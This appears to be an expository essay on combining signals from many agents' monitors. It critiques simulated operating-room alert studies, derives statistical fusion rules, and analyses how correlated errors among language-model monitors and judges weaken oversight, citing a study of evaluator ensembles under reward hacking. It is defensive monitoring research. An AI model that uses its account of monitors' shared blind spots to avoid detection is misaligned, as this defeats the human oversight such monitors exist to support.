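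Perez and colleagues describe a failure as occurring when one or more attributes reach a failure limit. If so, the case base cannot include a case in which a patient is harmed while every attribute stays within its limits. If moderate fatigue and moderate contamination multiplied into a large risk, they would count as a danger only once one of them became extreme. The method uses the state of the whole room to warn of failures, but it may be learning to predict ordinary individual ones.

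For the 2021 graph of fatigue and infection, Perez and colleagues write that the individual "failure threshold" has not been exceeded when the collective alert fires. But an individual alert limit may already have been crossed. If temperature has an alert limit of 39 and a failure limit of 40, a collective alert at 39.5 comes before the failure but after the patient's own alarm. The graph therefore can't show that a collective alert was needed. The run-up to case 2052 is better evidence, provided that the predefined thresholds there were individual alert limits.

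### A thousand consistent runs

The largest test in the 2021 paper covers 1,000 simulations. It reports a coefficient of variation of 7.1% for the predefined thresholds and 5.3% for the calculated ones. The coefficient, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how much results differ from run to run. Perez and colleagues regard anything below 15% as homogeneous and conclude that this confirms their method is effective.

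But an alarm can be consistently wrong. One that misses nine out of ten failures in every run has a coefficient of variation of zero. The coefficient for the predefined thresholds is also well under 15%, so by this standard they would be effective too, although they missed the failure at case 2052. In the abstract, Perez and colleagues call the calculated thresholds "more efficient than the predefined ones", while noting that the work is still confined to simulation. Detection and false alarm rates for each type of threshold could have supported that ranking, but the two coefficients don't.

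### Recorded operations

Perez's thesis comes closer to a test on real patients by comparing the simulator's output with 55 recorded states from four operations. Oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide and blood pressure come from the patients' records, but staff fatigue still comes from the exponential formula. The results leave out infection because the medical team judged its effect too marginal. The pair of risks used to illustrate collective alerts in 2020 was therefore never tested on recorded data.

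For this comparison Perez used a new method called similVar. It groups simulated attributes that changed by a similar ratio over the same interval and labels each group "normal" or "failure". A recorded state then gets the label of the most similar group. In principle, this can trigger an alert even if all current values are normal. However, the ratio doesn't show how high or low a value is. A temperature that rises from 37 to 37.4 changes by about the same ratio as one that rises from 39.6 to 40.03, but only the second crosses the failure limit of 40.

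After ten simulations, similVar's labels agreed with the recorded ones in 79.87% of cases. Five older grouping methods reached 37% to 39%, and three newer ones 77% to 79%. Perez also reports the individual results for one set of 29 states, seven of them failures, and these are enough to calculate the error rates.

| | After 1 simulation | After 10 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 5 of 7 (71%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
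| Normal states labelled as failures | 10 of 22 (45%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Agreement reported | 48% | 76% |

Agreement rose from 48% to 76% while the number of detected failures fell from five to three. The gain came from the normal states, which are about three times as common as failures. A program that always answered "normal" would also agree on 22 of the 29 states, or 76%, while detecting no failures. If the full set has a similar mix, 79.87% is barely better than never raising an alarm, and the older methods are much worse.

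In another part of the thesis, Perez looks for the interactions behind a collective hazard. He programmed links between pairs of attributes, such as noise and fatigue, and checked whether an algorithm could find them from correlations in the simulated data. With one setting, it found all ten. But the test counted a success whenever the linked pair appeared anywhere in the groups the algorithm returned, and it did not penalize extra links. In one run, the algorithm found the link between heart rate and carbon dioxide, but also two links that had not been programmed. With a looser correlation limit, it put all five attributes into one group every time, which guarantees a perfect score whatever the true links are.

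Perez also tested how well the simulator forecasts the room's future state, and reports a score of about 38%, against about 35% for a neural network. The score is the longest unbroken run of correct forecasts as a share of all forecasts. In a printed example of ten forecasts, eight are correct but the score is 60%, because the longest run is six. The score reflects sustained accuracy, but like overall agreement, it can be high for a program that always forecasts "normal".

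None of this work reports a false alarm rate for collective alerts in real operations. *A cluster-based approach to predict serious adverse events in surgery* (Perez, Lang and colleagues, 2021) presents similVar as a way to determine alert thresholds that nobody has defined in advance, but its abstract gives no error rates. The project's later slides propose a combination that staff could measure during surgery. *MASSAI* (Henriet, Philippe and colleagues) gives noise together with fatigue as an example of an interaction that leads to an adverse event, and lists operating room sensors as a future step.

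## Rules for combining the agents' signals

We can calculate the false alarm rate and detection rate for combination rules simpler than those in the simulated operating room if we know how the scores are distributed on safe and dangerous looks. The results depend heavily on whether a hazard raises many scores a little or one score a lot.

Suppose a monitor watches 20 agents. When there is no hazard, their scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent has a threshold of 3. A widespread hazard raises every score by 1.

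### Counting the agents over a limit

If p is the chance that one agent passes its threshold, the chance that at least one of n independent agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On a safe look, each agent has a 0.135% chance of crossing its threshold, which gives the alarm-if-any rule a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The hazard raises each agent's chance to 2.3%, but the rule still detects only 37% of dangerous looks, even though the hazard affects every agent.

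A lower limit, or bar, lets more agents contribute, but the alarm then has to wait for several of them to pass it. The chance that at least k of n agents pass is

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of n. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of combination rules, treat alarm-if-any as the special case k = 1. The table gives the results for four bars, each with a k that keeps false alarms below 3%.

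| Bar | Agents needed | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 20 | 2.7% | 37% |
| 2 | 3 of 20 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 1 | 7 of 20 | 2.9% | 94% |
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 92% |

With a bar of 1, about 3 of the 20 agents exceed the bar on an average safe look, and about 10 do on an average dangerous one. A count of 7 is therefore high for a safe look and low for a dangerous one.

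Abdelkader and colleagues point out that k has to change when some agents fail to report. If five of the 20 stop reporting and the rule still requires seven agents above the threshold, the detection rate falls from 94% to 70%. Lowering k to six raises it to 85%, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%.

### Adding the scores

Counting treats a score of 1.1 and a score of 2.9 alike. A sum keeps the difference:

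x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ c

On safe looks, the sum of the 20 scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A collective threshold of c = 8.64 gives the same 2.7% false alarm rate as alarm-if-any. The hazard raises the mean of the sum to 20, so the detection rate is 99.4%.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a number that reflects how much the hazard affects that agent. Suppose a different hazard raises the scores of five particular agents by 2 and leaves the other 15 unchanged. The plain sum detects 62% of these dangerous looks, because the 15 unaffected scores add only noise. A weighted sum that counts only the five affected scores detects 99.4%. But if the hazard strikes five other agents instead, this weighted sum detects only 2.7%, no better than its false alarm rate. Unequal weights therefore improve detection only if they favor the agents that the hazard affects.

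### The best rule for a known hazard

The statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out which rule detects the most at a given false alarm rate. Let f₀(x) be the probability, or probability density, of a set of scores x on a safe look, and f₁(x) the same for a dangerous look. The best rule raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio is high enough:

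f₁(x) / f₀(x) ≥ c

Each pattern of scores that triggers the alarm adds its f₀ to the false alarm rate and its f₁ to the detection rate. For a given false alarm rate, the monitor therefore achieves the highest detection rate by alerting on the patterns with the highest ratio of f₁ to f₀. Any other rule with the same false alarm rate replaces some of these patterns with ones that have a lower ratio, so it cannot detect more.

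If the agents' scores are independent on safe looks and also on dangerous ones, the ratio for the whole group is the product of the agents' own ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Σ ln [ f₁ᵢ(xᵢ) / f₀ᵢ(xᵢ) ] ≥ ln c

If an agent's score x is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the hazard raises its mean by δ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is δx − δ²/2. The best rule weights each agent's score by its δ and adds the results. In the 20-agent example every δ is 1, so the best rule is the plain sum. A single score of 1 is only 1.6 times as probable under danger as under safety, but 20 such scores together are about 22,000 times as probable.

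The user doesn't always need to know the size of the rise. Neyman and Pearson's first example is a sample of normal values whose mean may have shifted. They show that the same test, based on the sample mean, is best for every upward shift. The plain sum is therefore the best rule for any hazard that raises all 20 scores equally.

The best rule depends on how the hazard changes the scores. In Neyman and Pearson's second example, the mean stays fixed and the spread changes, and the best rule adds the squares of the scores. Suppose a hazard makes the 20 agents erratic, so that their scores still average 0 but have twice the standard deviation. At a false alarm rate of 2.7%, the plain sum detects only 17% of dangerous looks, because high and low scores cancel out, while the sum of squares detects 99%.

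The sum of logarithms can also fail if the agents' scores depend on each other. For the two vehicles on the narrow road, the sum is always 0, because neither vehicle's choice of side is evidence by itself. The monitor needs the joint probabilities of the two choices.

In practice, f₁ is harder to estimate than f₀. Looks taken while the system is safe are enough to estimate f₀, but estimating f₁ requires records of the danger or a trustworthy model of it.

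### Agents that report only yes or no

Some monitors forward only a verdict. For these, Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived a rule that weights each verdict by the reliability of its source. If agent i's monitor has detection rate Dᵢ and false alarm rate Fᵢ, the rule alerts when

Σ ln(Dᵢ/Fᵢ) over the yes reports + Σ ln[(1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ)] over the no reports ≥ ln c

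This is again a sum of log likelihood ratios, now calculated from the verdicts. It is the best way to combine the verdicts if they are independent given the true state and the monitors' error rates are known. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it to correlated verdicts.

For example, suppose a good monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and three poor ones have rates of 60% and 30%. The good monitor reports danger and the poor ones don't. A majority vote would not raise the alarm. But the good monitor's report multiplies the likelihood ratio by 95, and each poor monitor's failure to report danger multiplies it by 4/7. The combined ratio is about 18, which is strong evidence of danger.

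Transmission errors reduce the value of a verdict. Abdelkader and colleagues adjust the rates for a channel that flips a fraction ε of the reports, replacing each rate P with ε + (1 − 2ε)P. If a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a yes from it multiplies the ratio by 950. If the channel flips 1% of reports, that factor drops to 86, because most of the false alarms received then come from the channel.

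The detectors' error rates may be hard to obtain. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating them by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of all the others. This method needs no labelled examples of danger, but if the other detectors all miss the same kind of danger, a detector that correctly reports it will appear to be raising false alarms.

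*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) shows that when all monitors have the same error rates, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to counting how many report danger. It also proves that two such monitors are no better than one at the same false alarm rate. Suppose each has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Alerting when either reports danger gives a detection rate of 99.75% and a false alarm rate of 9.75%, while alerting only when both do gives 90.25% and 0.25%. Switching between these rules at random, half the time each, gives the original 95% and 5%. Improving on one monitor at that false alarm rate takes at least three.

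The loss from reducing scores to verdicts depends on the cutoff. In the 20-agent example, a monitor that receives only "over 3" or "not over 3" can do no better than alarm-if-any at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. It detects 37% of widespread hazards, while the full scores would allow it to detect 99.4%. With a cutoff of 1, the monitor loses much less information but still misses about 6% of dangerous looks, compared with 0.5% for the sum at the same false alarm rate.

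A little extra detail in each agent's report can recover most of the accuracy lost by sending only verdicts. Thomopoulos and colleagues compared three kinds of report from four sensors, each with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. With verdicts alone, the combined detection rate was 99.95% and the false alarm rate was 1.4%. When each sensor added one bit to indicate whether its reading was well clear of its threshold, the false alarm rate fell to 0.13% and the detection rate rose slightly, to 99.98%. With the raw readings, the detection rate was also 99.98% and the false alarm rate was 0.10%.

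It is hard to find the best threshold for every agent together with the best rule for combining their verdicts. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, note that even agents with identical signals sometimes do best with different thresholds, although using the same threshold for all of them usually reduces performance only slightly. They also cite a proof that, when there are many agents, raising the alarm if any agent does and raising it only if every agent does are both inferior rules.

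### Putting scores on a common scale

A plain sum gives a rise of 1 the same weight whichever agent it comes from. Suppose one of the 20 monitors reports on a scale ten times as large as the others, so that its scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the hazard raises them by 10. That monitor carries no more information than the others, but it now accounts for most of the random variation in the sum. At a false alarm rate of 2.7%, the sum's detection rate falls from 99.4% to 77%. If the scale is 100 times as large, the detection rate falls to 23%, not much better than the 18% from watching that one agent alone.

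The simplest fix is to standardize each score by subtracting its baseline mean and dividing by its baseline standard deviation. This works well if the scores have similarly shaped distributions. But three standard deviations above the mean is a rarer event for some scores than for others. A normally distributed score gets that high on 0.13% of safe looks, while an exponentially distributed score, which has a long upper tail, does so on 1.8%.

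A p-value corrects for the shape as well. It is the probability that a safe look would produce a score at least as high as the one observed, so a p-value of 0.01 is equally unusual for every monitor. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) takes different detectors that flag inputs unlike an AI model's training data, converts their scores to p-values, and then merges these into one.

Small p-values require a long baseline. If a score is higher than any recorded in 1,000 safe looks, those records give little basis for estimating whether such a score occurs once in 1,000 safe looks or once in a million. A small p-value also isn't evidence of danger if the score is just as rare on dangerous looks, since its likelihood ratio is then 1.

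### Fisher's combination of p-values

The statistician Ronald Fisher's method multiplies the p-values, or equivalently adds their logarithms:

F = −2 · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the tests are independent and the scores continuous, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom on safe looks (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017, *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*). The user can therefore set the collective threshold without knowing anything about the hazard. For 20 agents, F averages 40 on safe looks, and a threshold of 59 gives a false alarm rate of 2.7%.

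Fisher's method gives high scores more weight than a plain sum does. In the 20-agent example, a score of 5 contributes eight times as much to F as a score of 1. This weighting lowers the detection rate very little when the hazard is widespread, and the method still detects almost 99% of dangerous looks.

For each method, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy find the hazard for which it is the likelihood ratio test. Fisher's method is best, for example, when the scores are exponentially distributed waiting times and danger lengthens all of them by the same factor. If each agent normally takes ten seconds on average to answer a message, −ln p is its current delay in seconds divided by ten, so Fisher's method adds up the delays. When the scores are normal and danger raises them all equally, the best choice is Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value back to a standard normal score and adds those scores.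 In the 20-agent example, this gives the plain sum of the agents' scores.

In further simulations with scores from a different distribution, Fisher's method did best when the scores were larger than expected and poorly when they were smaller. Pearson's method, which adds the logarithms of 1 − p instead of p, showed the opposite pattern. A method with a convenient formula for its false alarm rate can therefore still be poor at detecting a particular danger.

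### When only one agent is affected

Suppose the hazard raises one agent's score by 4 and leaves the other 19 unchanged, and the monitor doesn't know in advance which agent it will be. The alarm-if-any rule detects 85% of these dangerous looks, because the affected agent's average score is 4, above its threshold of 3. The sum detects only 15%, because a rise of 4 is less than one standard deviation of the sum, and random variation in the other 19 scores usually hides it. The rule that requires seven agents to score above 1 detects only 7%, since one agent can add at most one to the count.

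This doesn't contradict Neyman and Pearson, because the likelihood ratio is different for this hazard. Each of the 20 agents could be the affected one, so the ratio is an average over the possibilities:

(1/20) · Σ exp(4xᵢ − 8)

The best rule weights scores exponentially, so a score of 3 contributes about 3,000 times as much as a score of 1. The rule therefore responds almost entirely to the highest score, much like alarm-if-any.

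Heard and Rubin-Delanchy criticize Tippett's method, which uses only the smallest p-value and amounts to alarm-if-any when all the agents have the same limit. They find it exactly optimal only under an odd condition, in which the other agents' scores are random but can never exceed the affected agent's, and conclude that it is "very difficult to justify in practice". But a rule can be nearly optimal without being exactly optimal, and alarm-if-any clearly beats the sum when a single agent is badly affected.

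Fisher's method falls between the two and detects about half of these dangers. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) similarly reports that Fisher's method can perform poorly when only some p-values carry a signal. *TFisher Tests* (2018) describes a compromise that combines only the smaller p-values, which are more likely to come from affected agents.

### A few weak signals among many

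In a very large group, a hazard may affect too few agents to noticeably change the sum of their scores, and raise each affected agent's score too little for it to stand out. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) gives the example of a bioweapon attack in its early stage, which slightly raises the rate of some symptom in a few unknown places.

Their method builds on a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's "higher criticism" compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at many levels of significance and keep the largest excess. With the p-values in increasing order, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎, the measure is

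HC = max over i of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √[ p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎) ]

where i runs up to a fixed fraction of n, such as half. At each step, i/n is the share of agents with p-values at least as small as p₍ᵢ₎, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share expected on a safe look. The denominator converts the excess into standard deviations. In effect, this is a k-of-n rule that tries many bars and keeps the most suspicious result.

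In one simulation, Donoho and Jin drew a million normal scores and raised 1,000 of them by about 2.04. At a false alarm rate of 2.7%, the sum would detect such a hazard 54% of the time and alarm-if-any 30%, while counting the scores above 4.07 would detect it about 95% of the time. With no hazard, an average of about 23 scores exceed that cutoff, and the hazard adds about 21. The best cutoff for such weak signals is high, about twice the rise, because an affected agent rarely exceeds it but an unaffected one is even less likely to. Higher criticism doesn't require choosing the cutoff in advance, but searching over many cutoffs requires a somewhat higher collective threshold.

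Donoho and Jin also determine how weak a signal can be before every method fails. They assume independent normal scores, with n^(1−β) of the n agents rising by √(2r ln n). As n grows, detection becomes reliable if r exceeds a boundary and impossible if r is below it:

- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary without requiring the values of β or r. Alarm-if-any does equally well only when β is at least ¾, or about 32 or fewer affected agents in a million. With 250 affected agents in a million, by the formulas, higher criticism needs a rise of about 1.7 and alarm-if-any needs about 1.9. Fisher's method fails throughout this range. These results hold for very large n, and Donoho and Jin caution that the number of scores needed can become enormous close to the boundary.

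Higher criticism is much less useful for 20 agents. A single score of 3 gives an HC of at least 5.9, and this happens on 2.7% of safe looks, so the collective threshold has to be at least that high. Seven agents just over a bar of 1 exceed the expected count by only 2.3 standard deviations, far too little for an alert. Donoho and Jin suggest a variant that ignores bars at p-values below 1/n, which reduces these extreme values in moderate samples. With 20 agents, however, the highest remaining bar is at a score of 1.64, so a lone agent with a score of 4 would count only as one more agent over that bar.

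### Running two rules together

The best rule depends on how many agents the danger is likely to affect. If that number is unknown, a monitor can run two rules at once and raise the alarm when either fires. Their combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of their separate rates. To keep the total within 2.7%, the monitor can allow each rule 1.35%, which raises the individual threshold from 3 to about 3.2 and the threshold on the sum from 8.6 to about 9.9.

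The table compares detection rates for three hazards. The false alarm rate is 2.7% for every rule except the count (2.9%) and the pair (slightly below 2.7%).

| Rule | All 20 rise by 1 | Five rise by 2 | One rises by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm-if-any | 37% | 59% | 85% |
| At least 7 over a bar of 1 | 94% | 51% | 7% |
| Plain sum | 99.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Fisher's method | 99% | about 83% | 49% |
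| Alarm-if-any and sum together | 99% | at most 73% | 80% |

The pair does less than one percentage point worse than the sum on widespread hazards, and about five points worse than alarm-if-any when one agent is affected. Fisher's method does better in the intermediate case, where five agents' scores rise moderately, because it uses all the scores while giving more weight to the high ones. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* also recommends an ensemble of two complementary methods, though both of its components combine p-values.

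Using a pair of rules also helps responders decide where to look. If only the sum triggers the alarm, the problem is more likely to be spread across the group, and responders can start with whatever the agents have in common.

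## When agents and monitors err together

Adding up the scores of 20 agents detected 99.4% of widespread hazards because the agents' random errors were independent and mostly cancelled out. But errors often aren't independent. Suppose each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, whether or not a hazard is present, perhaps because all the agents get busier at the same hours. Many scores then rise together for harmless reasons, and adding them up doesn't cancel that rise.

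The variance of the sum is now

n + n(n − 1)ρ = 20 + 380 × 0.2 = 96

where n is the number of agents and ρ the correlation. The standard deviation grows from 4.5 to 9.8. The old collective threshold of 8.64 lies less than one standard deviation above the safe average, and the false alarm rate jumps from 2.7% to about 19%. A threshold of 18.9 brings it back to 2.7%, but the detection rate falls from 99.4% to about 54%.

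The alarm-if-any rule degrades less. Its false alarm rate stays near 2.5%, and its detection rate falls from 37% to 30%. The sum is still the better rule for this hazard, but by a much smaller margin.

### Why more agents hardly help

The hazard raises the sum by n. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives the strength of the signal:

n / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ) = 1 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero, so the signal cannot exceed 1/√ρ. For a correlation of 0.2, that limit is 2.24 standard deviations. The 20 agents already reach 2.04, compared with 4.47 if their errors were independent. Even a million agents would detect only 62% of hazards at a false alarm rate of 2.7%.

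The same arithmetic gives an effective number of independent agents, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Here that number is 4.2, and adding agents can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 5. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies the formula to panels of judges. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their independent noise still averages out, so the panel's verdicts become steadier without becoming much less biased.

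### Shared models, shared data and repeated reports

AI agents and the AI programs that monitor them may run on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

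*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect on a panel of monitors. Nine models from seven developers judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

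Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all dangers, and any two of them err independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the third errs exactly when only one of the other two does, the three never all miss the same danger. If it errs exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three miss a quarter of dangers. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the factor of 2.5 is uncertain.

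Even agents with different models can share a data feed. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search company filings for numerical limits in debt contracts. All four read the same passages, selected by fixed rules from 15,600 filings. Other models then read a sample of the filings in full and estimated that about one in twenty filings that all four had marked as containing no limit did contain one. Gun traced all 16 shared misses in the main sample to rules the four had in common, such as which passages they read and which clauses the prompt asked for.

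Repetition is a more extreme case, because copies of one report are perfectly correlated. Suppose an agent's warning has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so it doubles the odds of danger. If danger is present in 2% of the agent's checks, one warning raises the probability to about 4%. If four other agents pass the warning on and the monitor treats all five reports as independent, it multiplies the original odds by 32 and estimates the probability at about 40%. In the Gradient Institute's supply-chain example, several agents planned for 105,000 units, all relying on the same misread chart.

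The simplest remedy for repetition is to count independent sources instead of reports. To do this, the monitor needs a record of where each agent got its information, which paraphrasing can obscure. The monitor can also group agents too broadly. If two agents read the same feed but one of them also inspects the machine, counting them as one source discards the evidence from the inspection.

### Agreement doesn't reveal a shared error

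If the same error is added to every monitor's score, the differences between the scores stay the same, so disagreement between monitors does not reveal the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that the scores cannot identify such an error without an external reference or further assumptions. Test cases with known answers can provide that reference.

A shared error that stays constant is easier to remove, because it cancels when the monitor compares two scores. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied programs that simulate users' answers to questions in different countries. The programs shared 58% of their error variance, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. Comparing countries removed this constant part and cut the average error from 0.199 to 0.166. Subtracting each agent's baseline works the same way, but it can't remove a shared error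 that changes from one check to the next.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presents a check that can sometimes prove that two models share an error, even when the right answer is unknown. The researchers asked pairs of models about both a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check detects nothing. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset.

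### Weighting by the covariance

If the correlations between the agents' errors are known, a monitor can use some scores to correct others. For normally distributed scores with covariance matrix Σ, the best weights for combining them are Σ⁻¹δ, where δ lists how much the hazard raises each score.

Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and the hazard raises the scores of five known agents by 2. Adding up those five scores detects 92% of dangerous looks at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The best weights raise detection to 99.4% at the same false alarm rate. They also use the other 15 agents, giving each a weight of about −0.26 for every 1 given to an affected agent. Those 15 scores reflect the size of the shared error on each look, so the negative weights subtract it.

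The method gains nothing when the hazard raises all 20 scores equally, because there is no unaffected agent to help estimate how much of the rise is noise. The best weights are then equal, so the method gives the same result as the plain sum, with a detection rate of 54%.

Estimating the matrix is also hard. For 20 agents it contains 190 correlations, and small errors in them can produce bad weights. Kohli tried such weights on the judges. On one dataset, the weights closed 21% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, but on another they did worse than the majority vote.

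The monitor does not need the matrix to control false alarms if it has a long record of safe looks on which it scored all the agents together. It can compute the sum for each of those looks and set the threshold from the results, which already include the effect of any correlation. This does not avoid the lower detection rate.

### Combinations that hold under dependence

Without such a record, a monitor may have the distribution of each agent's score on safe looks but not the joint distribution of the scores. Fisher's method is risky here because its usual threshold is valid only if the scores are independent. With a correlation of 0.2, its threshold of 59 would produce a false alarm rate of about 15%.

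The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of agents. It keeps the false alarm rate within its limit however the scores depend on each other, because the chance that at least one agent passes its threshold is at most the sum of the agents' individual chances. The alarm-if-any rule with a threshold of 3 is this method at a false alarm rate of 2.7%.

*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) gives corrections that make several averages equally safe. The geometric mean of the p-values, which is equivalent to Fisher's method, must be multiplied by e, about 2.72. For 20 agents, that raises the threshold for Fisher's statistic from 59 to about 185, while a widespread hazard produces a statistic of only about 89 on average. The harmonic mean, which gives the smallest p-values the most influence, must be multiplied by about 5.5 for 20 agents. *Sub-uniformity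 of harmonic mean p-values* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the uncorrected harmonic mean gives too many false alarms even when the p-values are independent. It recommends alternatives such as the Simes method, which multiplies the k-th smallest of n p-values by n/k and takes the lowest result. The Simes method is valid under many kinds of dependence, though not all.

An e-value is a non-negative number, such as a likelihood ratio, whose average on safe looks is at most 1. The average of several e-values is therefore also an e-value, however they depend on one another, and it reaches 37 on at most 2.7% of safe looks. *E-values* (2019) shows that when the dependence can take any form, the plain average is essentially the only useful way to merge e-values that counts them all equally. In the 20-agent example, however, an agent's likelihood ratio averages only 2.7 on dangerous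 looks, so an alarm set at 37 would rarely fire.

The table shows how high the scores must be to trigger each alarm at a false alarm rate of at most 2.7%.

| Rule | Score needed if all 20 are equal | Score needed by one agent if the rest are at 0 | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, threshold 18.9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | correlation of 0.2 |
| Simes | 1.9 | 3.0 | many kinds |
| Geometric mean × e | 2.3 | 12.3 | any |
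| Harmonic mean × 5.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | any |
| Bonferroni | 3.0 | 3.0 | any |
| Average likelihood ratio | 4.1 | 7.1 | any |

A widespread hazard raises the average score only to 1, so protecting against every possible dependence gives up most of the benefit of combining scores. Simes is an easy improvement on Bonferroni when its conditions hold, because it fires whenever Bonferroni does and also responds to several moderately high scores.

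### Monitors from different model families

Using monitors from different developers should make their errors less alike. How much this helps depends on how often each monitor errs. If two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss the same danger at a rate of

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Gorbett and colleagues apply this formula to two models that accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families on five datasets, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of reading, choosing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

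For two monitors that each miss 10% of dangers, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. Halving each monitor's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the joint rate to 2.0%. A more accurate second monitor may therefore help more than an unrelated one.

Kohli's results also give little support to choosing judges from different developers. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.9 independent ones, less than the full panel was worth. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators, but people are slower and more expensive.

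### When moving together is the warning

So far, correlated noise has been equally present on safe and dangerous looks, but sometimes the correlation appears only when there is danger. Suppose the 20 agents' scores are independent on safe looks but have a correlation of 0.5 on dangerous ones, with the same mean and standard deviation as before. Each agent's own scores then have the same distribution on both kinds of look, so no individual threshold can separate them. The sum still averages 0, but its standard deviation rises from 4.5 on safe looks to 14.5 on dangerous ones. An alarm that fires when the sum is unusually high or low detects about half of these dangers at a false alarm rate of 2.7%.

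Subtracting the shared movement as noise would remove the evidence this alarm depends on. A monitor therefore has to compare how strongly the agents move together in safe observations and in those before known trouble. If the correlation is the same in both, it belongs in the baseline, but if it rises before trouble, the monitor should track it and raise the alarm when it increases.

### Crowding

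Agents that share one weakness may all look normal, because each behaves like most of the others. In August 2007, many quantitative investment funds held similar positions and sold them at the same time, which added to their losses. Wang (2026) argues in *From Risk Scoring to Risk Allocation* that the common states are the dangerous ones in crowded systems like this, whereas an anomaly detector looks for rare states.

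Wang tested this on daily financial data with 18 measures, including share returns, bond yields and volatility. Wang fitted a statistical model to data up to 2021 to estimate how densely past days clustered around each combination of values, then scored 523 trading days from January 2024 to February 2026, treating higher density as riskier. Wang also calculated a fragility score, which divides the density by the recent variance, so days that are both common and unusually calm score highest.

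Density predicted unusually large market falls within the next 5, 10 and 20 days with AUROCs of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.96, respectively. Wang describes all five anomaly detectors as scoring below 0.80, although the best reached 0.802 at 5 days. The fragility score did no better than density alone. A hidden Markov model, which sorts days into a few market regimes, reached 0.92 at 5 days but only 0.77 at 20 days.

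These results rest on very few crashes. Only 4 of the 523 days counted as positive for the 5-day target, 9 for the 10-day target and 24 for the 20-day target. One crash can make several consecutive days positive, so all four may come from the same crash. Wang also scored days in a market, not agents, and had no direct data on who held which positions. Familiar-looking days preceded the few large falls in this period, but the test doesn't show that crowding caused those falls or that density would work as a risk score for other groups of agents.

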